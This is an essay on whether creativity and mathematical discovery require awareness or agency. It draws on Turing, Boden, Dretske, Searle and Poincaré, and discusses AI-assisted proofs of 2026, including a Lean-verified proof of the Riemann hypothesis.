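# Creativity Without Awareness or Agency: Whether a System Can Create Without Knowing It and Without Acting

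## What do creating, being aware and acting mean here?

Creativity without awareness or agency is the production of something new and valuable by a thing that does not know it is producing it, or that does not act in producing it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. The usual candidates are computer programs, biological evolution and the parts of human thinking that the thinker is not aware of. A chess program shows that something can function intelligently, meaning that it reliably produces results that meet the standards of a cognitive task, whatever else is true of it. The dispute is over what more, if anything, the word "creative" requires. Some people say it requires a form of awareness, such as experience or self-knowledge, and others say it requires intention, which belongs to agency. People tend to mix the two answers, as they did in an exchange of 1949 and 1950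 that much of the later debate goes back to.

On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture in London called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto from its own thoughts and feelings, rather than "by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. *The Times* reported the lecture the next day, and a day later it printed a response from the mathematician Alan Turing, Jefferson's colleague at the University of Manchester. As Gonçalves recounts in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Turing thought the comparison a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. Two seminars on mind and machine followed in Manchester that autumn and winter. Jefferson gave Turing an offprint of the lecture, and Turing wrote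 a longer answer.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) quoted Jefferson's demand and called it the "argument from consciousness". He replied that, taken strictly, it leads to solipsism. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid this problem by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then pointed to the viva voce, an oral examination already used to show whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. In his imagined example, an examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that it would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, it adds, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine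 explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as "an easy contrivance".

The viva is a good answer to the charge of parroting. It is much weaker evidence of feeling, since a machine might defend its choice of season well and feel nothing. Turing granted that consciousness was mysterious but denied that anyone had to clear up the mystery before asking whether machines think. Jefferson was not persuaded. Gonçalves notes that in 1953 Jefferson described Turing as one of those who believe that, because machines can make choices, we have no right to deny them self-consciousness. Making choices bears on agency, while self-consciousness is a form of awareness, so inferring self-consciousness from choices needs a separate argument.

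### Creating

Psychologists mostly use the "standard definition" of creativity, under which something is creative if it is new and valuable. Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* reports that the article that set out this definition, which Runco also co-wrote, is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*. Newness alone isn't enough, because a random string of letters may be new but worthless. The value condition is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird's example of an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. Hills and Bird think the device may be creative even though it has no value even to its maker.

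Definitions of creativity often add that a creative thing must be surprising. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden holds this view, and her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) also distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who had it, and historically creative if nobody else has had it before either. Newton's calculus would be psychologically creative even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton worked it out for himself. Everything historically creative is also psychologically creative, so Boden thinks the psychological sense is the one that needs explaining.

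Her definition mentions a person, which makes it hard to apply to the disputed cases. Evolution has no mind, so a wing can't be new to it. For a computer system that learns from examples, "new to it" has to be defined, perhaps as absent from the examples or as too different from them to count as a copy. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the psychological sense directly to AI systems, which seems workable so long as "new" means something like "not copied".

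Boden sorts creativity into three kinds according to how the new idea comes about:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Add wings to a horse and the result is Pegasus.
- Exploratory creativity happens inside a "conceptual space", her term for a style of thinking with its own rules, and turns up something that the rules always allowed. English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used six of them on Scrooge before he got to "old sinner".
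- Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music come back to its home key, and so arrived at atonal music, which had been impossible under the old rules.

Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial rule change allows something the rules had excluded. The three definitions describe what happens to ideas and rules, and none mentions awareness or intention. Anyone who thinks creativity needs a conscious subject or an agent therefore has to add that requirement and defend it.

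People also apply "creative" to products (such as a design or a proof), to the processes that lead to them, and to whoever or whatever produces them. The standard definition fits products most easily, and on a product-first view, a process or producer is creative if it yields creative products. On what *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls a process-first view, one has to know how a thing came about before calling anything creative. The difference matters in cases like AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with strategies that experts did not know. One can call its moves creative and still doubt that the computation behind them was a creative process, or that the program deserves any credit. Brainard points out a weaker use in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, where a painter's brush and palette are "creative tools" because they have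 a part in creative work. A company that advertises its language model as creative may mean little more than that.

### Being aware

Jefferson wanted the machine both to feel and to know that it had written the sonnet, which are different requirements. Feeling belongs to phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when one hears a chord resolve. Knowing that one wrote the sonnet is self-awareness, which means representing oneself as the one who is doing something or has done it.

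A more functional notion, which philosophers often call access consciousness, lies between them. Information is available to a system in this sense if the system can reason with it, use it to guide its behaviour and, where it has language, report it. Turing's viva tests for this by requiring the witness to apply what it knows about metre and winter to a question it has not seen before.

In ordinary artistic work, some of these can be present without the others. Boden observes that the rules of a style are usually implicit, largely or even wholly. So a composer may hear every note she writes, and know that she is composing, while following a rule she could not state.

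Turing argued that a machine can be its own subject matter in a modest sense, since a program can predict the effects of changes to its own structure, or revise itself after observing the results of its own behaviour. This limited self-representation does not require us to suppose that the machine feels anything. A machine's fluent talk about itself is even weaker evidence of awareness. Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to write a poem and then explain how it had written it. The model confidently listed its decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB. A correct answer would not have proved much more, because a model can identify the rhyme scheme from the finished poem, as any reader can.

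### Acting

To act is to do something, rather than to have something happen in or through oneself. When water freezes into an intricate snowflake, nobody has done anything. In a harder example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a snowboarder's tracks make a pleasing pattern when seen from high above, though she doesn't know it. She is acting, since she is snowboarding on purpose, but she doesn't make the pattern on purpose. Whether someone acts therefore depends on which result is in question, and on the usual view, acting requires a reason or an intention directed at that result.

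A weaker notion, minimal agency, also covers goal-directed activity by a whole system without beliefs, intentions or reflection. Jefferson discussed a mechanical tortoise, of the sort associated with the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, that would move away from bright light, cold and damp. The tortoise might count as a minimal agent, though on the usual view it does not act at all.

A definition of agency can settle in advance whether a system can have agency without awareness. According to Pearson and colleagues, writers on creativity generally take intentional agency to mean acting on goals that one *consciously* represents and desires. On that definition, nothing that lacks awareness can have intentional agency, so asking whether a system has it includes asking whether the system is aware. Pearson and colleagues use the word "agent" alone for any goal-directed system, which makes agents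 very common. It seems better to define an agent as something that acts, without mentioning consciousness, so that anyone who thinks action requires consciousness has to argue for it.

The AI systems in this debate are of two main kinds. A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or sound, usually in response to a written request (a "prompt"). Training starts with random connection strengths between the network's units and adjusts them over a vast number of examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. A large language model learns this way to predict the next word of a text, and it writes by predicting one word after another. An agentic AI system is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory to pursue a task over many steps. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes systems that break a programming task into smaller problems, run tests, fix the code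 and return a solution only once it meets every requirement. The industry calls these systems "agents", but whether they act is a separate question.

### Keeping the questions apart

Whether creativity requires awareness or agency is a separate question from whether a given system has either. The first is about the concept of creativity, and a philosopher could answer it without looking at a machine. The second is about the machine. Someone who wants to show that a language model is not creative needs both a requirement for creativity and a reason to think the model fails it.

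The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in this way from consciousness. The philosophers Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul argue from agency, using the agency condition, which says that nothing is creative unless it comes from an agent's intentional action. Langland-Hassan replies to both arguments that it is not obvious that AI systems lack the required feature, and that human artists often seem to create without it. Neil Young, for example, says he stops writing a song as soon as he notices himself thinking. Each reply can succeed or fail independently of the other, and so can each argument. If some model turned out to have experiences, Hoel's case against that model would fail, but this would not affect the case from agency.

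The table sorts a few makers by whether they are aware and whether they act. "Aware" means only that the maker has experiences during the making. "Acts" means that producing this particular thing is something the maker does.

| | Acts in making it | Does not act in making it |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | A poet who changes a word so that the line scans | A snowboarder whose tracks form a pattern she knows nothing about. Contested: a songwriter to whom a line comes unbidden |
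| Not aware | Contested: an agentic AI system that writes and tests a program until it works | Water that freezes into a snowflake. Contested: a generative model that writes a poem when prompted |

The songwriter is a contested case because she sat down to write and chose to keep the line, so perhaps she acted even though she didn't make the line come to her. People also dispute how to classify the AI systems on both awareness and action. Some doubt that anyone knows these systems lack experience, and there is no agreement on whether pursuing a task through many steps counts as acting.

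The lower left cell is the only one without an undisputed occupant. Perhaps everything that acts also feels, or perhaps philosophers have defined action in a way that keeps the cell empty. The mechanical tortoise would go there on the thin notion of agency, though it makes nothing. Cases can also change cells depending on what "aware" means. The snowboarder has experiences all the way down the hill, but she does not know that she is making a pattern. If "aware" meant self-aware, she would be in the same cell as the snowflake.

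## Can a system do mathematics without knowing that it does?

Schools teach arithmetic as a routine. A child can multiply 47 by 36 on paper if she knows her times tables and where to write the carried digit. She doesn't need to know why the method works, and many adults who use it couldn't explain why.

In "On Computable Numbers" (1936), Turing described a "computer", which then meant a person who calculates, working on a strip of paper divided into squares. The person can see only a few squares at a time and is always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The visible symbols and the state of mind together determine the next step, in which the person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps enters a different state of mind. Turing divided the work until each operation was so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing it further.

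Turing showed that computation does not require the clerk's "state of mind," because a written note can replace it. Suppose the clerk stops after every step, leaves a note explaining how to continue, and forgets everything. Anyone who picks up the note can take the next step. The state of mind therefore amounts to an entry in a finite table of instructions, and a machine with that table can compute whatever the clerk can.

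Working out a sum consists of taking certain steps in the right order, and none of the steps requires a grasp of the whole or of what the symbols stand for. So anything that takes the steps calculates, whether or not it knows that it does. Turing's analysis supports well the claim that the steps require no grasp of the whole. It gives much less support to the claim that taking the steps is all there is to calculating, which is the claim critics attack.

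The philosopher Daniel Dennett called doing a task well without understanding it "competence without comprehension." In "Darwin's 'Strange Inversion of Reasoning'" (2009), he paired Turing with Darwin. An early critic had complained that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepted this description and thought Turing had discovered something similar about arithmetic, that a perfect computing machine doesn't need to know what arithmetic is. He still thought comprehension was real, but that it comes in degrees and grows out of many layers of competence. An adding machine's lack of comprehension is therefore little evidence that a far more capable system lacks it too.

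### What does a half adder compute?

A half adder is about the smallest circuit that adds. It has two input wires and two output wires, each at either a high or a low voltage. Engineers usually read high as 1 and low as 0. One output, the "sum", comes from an XOR gate, which gives a high voltage when exactly one input is high. The other, the "carry", comes from an AND gate, which gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high. To add 1 and 1, an engineer sets both inputs high. The AND gate gives high and the XOR gate gives low, so the carry is 1 and the sum is 0. Together they make 10, which is two in binary.

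Now leave the circuit alone and read low as 1 and high as 0.

| Inputs | Outputs (carry, sum) | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | 0 and 0 give 00 (zero) | 1 and 1 give 11 (three) |
| low, high | low, high | 0 and 1 give 01 (one) | 1 and 0 give 10 (two) |
| high, low | low, high | 1 and 0 give 01 (one) | 0 and 1 give 10 (two) |
| high, high | high, low | 1 and 1 give 10 (two) | 0 and 0 give 01 (one) |

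On the new reading, the XOR gate is an XNOR gate, which gives 1 when its inputs agree, and the AND gate is an OR gate. The same unchanged circuit now gives one more than the sum of its inputs instead of their sum, so 1 and 1 make three.

The trick doesn't work on a full adder, which also takes in a carry from the column to its right, because it gives correct sums on both readings. But if we read its inputs one way and its outputs the other, the outputs are no longer the sums of the inputs. So the voltages alone don't determine which function of numbers a circuit computes.

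### "We add with machines"

In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that machines do not add, even though people use them to add. Adding is something one does with numbers, while a calculator manipulates physical tokens that people take to stand for numbers. What the tokens mean has no effect on how the calculator manipulates them. If everyone agreed to swap which voltage, high or low, stands for 1 and which for 0, the half adder would behave exactly as before. Dretske thought that a machine could add only if its symbols meant something to the machine and their meaning helped to explain what it did with them.

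The slogan is about agency, but the argument behind it is about meaning. As a claim about agency, the slogan doesn't prove much, because using something to do a job doesn't show that the thing isn't doing the job too. When a shopkeeper adds up the week's sales with a bookkeeper's help, the bookkeeper is also adding.

The argument about meaning is better, and the usual reply is to look for something other than an observer's choice that could fix what a symbol means. On causal accounts, a symbol's meaning depends on what causes it. Suppose each input of the half adder is connected to a turnstile that sets the wire high when somebody walks through, and the outputs drive a display of how many people have entered. A high input then carries the information that one person has passed. Anyone who insists on the swapped reading has to hold that a turnstile signals "one" when nobody has come in, and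 that the display is wrong.

A causal link alone is too crude to settle what a signal means. If a turnstile jams and sends a high signal with nobody there, we want to call that an error, but if meaning were only causal, the signal would mean "a person or a jam". Ruth Millikan and other philosophers therefore add function, so that a signal means what design, natural selection or learning put it there to indicate. Dretske himself relied on learning. If a state comes to control behaviour *because* of what it indicates, its meaning does help to explain what the system does.

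On functional-role accounts, a symbol's meaning depends instead on how it connects with other symbols and with the system's inputs and outputs. As the table shows, the half adder is too simple for these connections to settle what its symbols mean. Fewer rival interpretations fit a system that does more with its numerals, such as counting things, comparing totals and checking one method against another.

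A defender of Dretske can still object that the turnstile's function comes from whoever wired it up, so its meaning is borrowed. That objection seems right for the turnstile but is less clearly right for a neural network, because training shaped the network's internal states and nobody assigned them meanings. Still, the training text consists of signs that people had already given meanings to, so the network's meanings may be borrowed from those people instead. None of these accounts mentions experience, so if any of them is right, a system could add, in Dretske's demanding sense, without being aware of anything.

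### Machines that follow no rule

Wittgenstein asked in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagined one that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. Wittgenstein thought it essential to mathematics that people also use its signs "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics, as when they count sheep or pay bills. The accidental machine's marks have no such use, so on his view it is hard to say that they are about numbers.

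Wittgenstein raised a related problem in the *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil learning to continue a series by adding 2 does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, and insists on having gone on in the same way. The numbers up to 1,000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", so past behaviour can't settle which rule the pupil was following. He looked for the answer in training, correction and custom, which give people a shared way of telling a right continuation from a wrong one. A machine with a slipping gear merely does something else, and people call it a malfunction because they have a rule to compare it with. The machine may therefore act in accord with a rule without following one.

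This is a serious objection, but it doesn't make awareness a requirement. Wittgenstein denied that a feeling of understanding tells anyone how to go on. He asked for a practice in which mistakes count as mistakes, and a calculator in a shop already has a place in one. People settle bills with its answers, and a customer who gets a wrong total complains. A critic may also want the machine to take part in the correcting. Some systems do that to a degree, including the programming systems described earlier, which run tests and fix their own code. Whether this is self-correction or only more machinery is the same dispute again, so I don't expect an example to end it.

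### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the book directs, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

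The man in Searle's story does what Turing's clerk does, with different symbols. Suppose that the slips of paper carry sums in numerals he has never seen, and that a shopkeeper outside uses his replies to total her bills. The totals are right, but the man doesn't know that they are totals or that he has been doing arithmetic. Searle grants the man's competence from the start and denies only his comprehension, so for mathematics the story is more an illustration of Dennett's phrase than an objection to it.

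Searle's Chinese room does bear on whether such a system could also understand. One reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still understand no Chinese. His critics reply that the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system he is running lacks understanding, just as a single neuron's ignorance doesn't show that the person whose brain it is in lacks it. Another reply, which draws on the causal accounts, is that the program could be put in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are linked to things. Searle thought the camera signals would only be more meaningless shapes to the man inside. That is true, but the objection again assumes that the system can understand only if the man does.

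### From calculation to discovery

The clerk and the man in the room both follow a method that somebody gave them. Research mathematics is different because nobody has a method known to work on an open problem. A mechanical procedure could in principle generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one, but this would take absurdly long for any interesting theorem. Someone could therefore accept everything above about adding and still think that discovery requires a mind that knows what it is looking for.

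In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, eighty years after Erdős posed it. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only barely faster than *n*, but the model's construction exceeds that limit. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. A few weeks earlier an amateur had solved another Erdős problem with a subscription to GPT-5.4 Pro. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that people had missed the solution because they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one."

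That July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after a weekend's work with AI. The conjecture says, roughly, that a map given by polynomials has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. So this case doesn't fit well with the idea of a machine trying everything. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts it with Alpöge's results on Hadamard matrices a month later. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in Greek that draws on *The Guardian*, mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian result and saw that they had been approaching the problem wrongly, while the Hadamard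 result was a huge advance that gave no clue to how it had been reached.

The case with the least human steering is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions, each about at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, any method needs a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a faster method would refute it. Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation that month with a machine-checked proof, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People formulated the hypothesis and had cared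 about it for a quarter of a century, but if "no human input" is accurate, no person supplied the idea that settled it.

Anthropic describes a smaller case in which someone asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but along the way it obtained a different new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Its output included an offer to write the work up as a paper and a recommendation that a human number theorist check it. A system that can tell a new result from a failed attempt and flag it as needing a check has at least functional awareness, because it can use and report that information. This is more awareness than Turing's clerk needs, but it is not evidence of experience.

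### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so that software can check every step. Instead of a paper, Alpöge released a note of a few pages saying who had contributed what.

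The argument's model was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by building an auxiliary function that is zero at every solution. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counted with multiplicity. If it vanishes ten times over at each solution, each solution counts as ten zeros, so there can be at most a tenth as many solutions. Checking multiplicity involves taking derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge needed a substitute for that part of the method.

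By Alpöge's account, he combined two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, then guided the work to a setting where something similar might happen. The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. Each lift imitates a little more multiplicity. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for primes up to X. Alpöge counts this among tens of such occasions and picked it as the one that would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which Steven Strogatz of Cornell thought that Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

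In presenting the proof, Alpöge was unusually open about what he didn't follow. He wrote that he was giving a complete argument before he had mastered a large area of the mathematics around it. In particular, he had little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which the later part of the argument relies on. Claude compiled the timeline in his note. Where Claude was the expert, Alpöge was paraphrasing a machine-written summary that, he warned, "might make zero sense".

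People can know that the proof is right because the kernel, a small core program in Lean, tests each step against the axioms and the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. The kernel works much like Turing's clerk, because the check does not depend on understanding what a zeta function is or why anyone cares about primes.

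A checker can only confirm that the code proves the statement in the file, so someone must also check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the day after the release, reports four checks. The statement was the one experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the Mathlib statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two whose own reliability has been formally proved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT recompiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

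None of this required anyone to know how the argument goes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew it was correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later said that the number was a joke and that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

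So there can be a correct proof that no human understands, including the person who released it. Claude may still have understood it in some sense, depending on what understanding a proof involves.

### Proving, finding and understanding

Mathematicians often prove a theorem again when they already know that it is true. The logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that dates back to the ancient Greek mathematician Diophantus. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product: 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². One can prove this with school algebra by multiplying out and rearranging:

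(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Every step is easy to check, but the result still looks like a coincidence. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + b*i*, where *i* is a square root of −1. The "norm" of such a number is a² + b², so every sum of two squares is the norm of one of these numbers. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a norm and therefore a sum of two squares, which proves the theorem. This proof also shows where to look for similar theorems, namely in other number systems that have norms.

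Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities. To understand a proof is to be able to justify its steps and to find it or others like it. He sets aside how the abilities come about, so students, communities of mathematicians and neural networks can all have them. On his account, a system with no experiences could understand mathematics. He quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most readers want a proof to look like the work of "an intelligence constantly conscious of the end to be attained". Avigad's account keeps the sense of direction but does not require consciousness, which is a large departure from Poincaré.

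Claude's abilities are easier to investigate than what goes on inside it. If Alpöge's account of the chain is accurate, Claude carried an idea from one domain into another where nobody had used it, and Avigad lists seeing an analogy between two mathematical domains among the relevant abilities. AI systems seem to be weaker at explaining. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, whom Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος quotes, says the AI proofs she has examined bury the ideas, and that developers train the models to find answers rather than to help people understand them. We would be puzzled by a human expert who could find such proofs but not explain them, yet these systems seem to have the first ability without the second quite often.

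William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether their work enables people to understand mathematics better. He was thinking partly of the four colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computing. Few people doubted the result, but many disliked the proof. Boston Review quotes the British mathematician Frank Bonsall, who thought a proof must give us personal understanding, and that it can't if part of the argument is "hidden away in a box". Appel and Haken did at least understand their strategy, and knew what the computer was checking and why. In the Riemann proof, some of the ideas are hidden too.

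By Thurston's measure, the Riemann proof had achieved little when it appeared. In March, according to Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. But in November, The New Indian Express reports, he said, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He also compared the method to strip-mining. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whom Alpöge thanks in his note, as saying that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all.

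These judgements date from the first days after the release and may not last. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already circulated a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November, according to unwire.hk. There is also a recent precedent in the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that an OpenAI model proved in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that this proof turned out to use many things that people had toyed with but never put together. He thinks the ingredients of the new proof are completely different. James Maynard, also of Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory and how much is existing technique. Until that is known, it is hard to say how creative the proof is, however impressive it was to find.

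### Is it mathematics?

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng denies that the AI-generated proof is mathematics. In an *Observer* article quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to inventing a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have "nothing to do with mountaineering".

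One reply uses David Hilbert's definition of proof from about a century ago, which Nesterov sets out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). A proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule: if A and "A implies B" both appear earlier, one may write B. The definition doesn't mention a prover, so by that standard the Lean code contains a proof, whatever produced it. But Cheng could accept this and say that mathematics is an activity, like mountaineering, and that producing proofs is only part of it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' values, likewise says that proofs impart understanding as well as certainty.

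A better reply is that the comparison fails because a helicopter leaves no route for climbers to follow, while a proof records every step. People can follow this one, shorten it and use parts of it elsewhere, as they did within days for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It is currently far too long for anyone to work through in full, but mathematicians have often had to turn an unwieldy first proof into a readable one, and that work is mathematics by anybody's definition. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago likewise sees the proof as the start of work on the hypothesis. Hindustan Times reports that he defended Alpöge by comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of all possible books and doesn't pretend to be its author in the usual way.

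Cheng's position also becomes awkward if there are two proofs of the same theorem. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same problem for almost twelve years without AI. The draft is incomplete and takes quite a different approach. If Masullo finishes it, Cheng would have to count his proof as mathematics and Alpöge's as something else because of how each came about. One can hold such a process-first view, but Alpöge's choice of strategy was also part of the process, and it looks like ordinary mathematical work. Cheng's denial fits the 3-SAT algorithm better, because no human contributed to its core idea.

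Even there, the result is useful regardless of where it came from. So is the Lean code, which also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a large family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists have published many theorems that assume the generalised hypothesis. Those that need only the Dirichlet case now hold without that assumption, although no number theorist can yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

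## How much human calculation and invention happens outside awareness?

People also get results without knowing how they got them. The best-known account is by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who in 1908 described discovering what he called Fuchsian functions nearly thirty years earlier. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that no such functions could exist. One evening he drank black coffee, which he didn't usually do, and couldn't sleep. In the passage quoted by Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*, he writes that "ideas rose in crowds" and collided until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that one class of the functions existed.

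Some time later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about his mathematics. At Coutances he boarded an omnibus, and as he put his foot on the step it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He didn't check the idea, because he was in the middle of a conversation, but he felt certain of it. He verified it when he got home to Caen.

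Poincaré, in *L'Invention Mathématique*, explained such episodes by unconscious combination. Conscious work on a problem sets certain ideas in motion, and they keep combining after the thinker has turned to something else. Most of the combinations are useless, but the inventor almost never becomes aware of those. In a passage reproduced by The Marginalian (2012), Poincaré compares the inventor to an examiner who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination. He thought a feeling for mathematical beauty did this early sorting, so on his theory people select ideas unconsciously as well as generate them.

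He wrote, however, that unconscious work never produces the finished result of a long calculation, because applying fixed rules takes discipline, attention and will, and therefore consciousness. He also thought unconscious work was fruitful only if conscious work came before and after it. The feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, especially about ideas that came to him in bed when he was half asleep.

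### What people can report about their own ideas

Other inventors tell similar stories. In *Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), Hadamard says that a noise once woke him abruptly and a solution he had long been looking for came to him at once. The songwriter Paul Simon says he tries not to think about what a song should say. Langland-Hassan quotes him as saying that if he makes the words up consciously, he only gets what he saw on television or read in the paper, and nothing from "the underground river of your subconscious". Neil Young stops when he notices himself thinking and starts again when an idea comes to him out of nowhere.

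These people are good witnesses to some things. If Simon says he had no plan for a line before it came, that is decent evidence that he had no conscious plan. But he knows no better than anyone else what produced the line, since by his own account he wasn't aware of the process. He can't have observed the underground river, which is a theory about where his lines come from.

In an experiment published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once, and asked participants to tie them together. One solution was to hang a weight on one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord as if by accident, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Most didn't mention the moving cord when he asked how they had thought of the solution. One of them, a psychology professor, said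 he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

So people can use a hint without knowing that they have used it, which supports Poincaré's theory but weakens his testimony. The professor's monkeys were probably not the real explanation, even though he was asked almost immediately, and Poincaré was recalling events from decades before. He could easily have forgotten a half-formed thought on the way to Coutances. Accounts like his are also selective, because people don't write essays about the trips on which no idea came to them.

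### Sums that nobody saw

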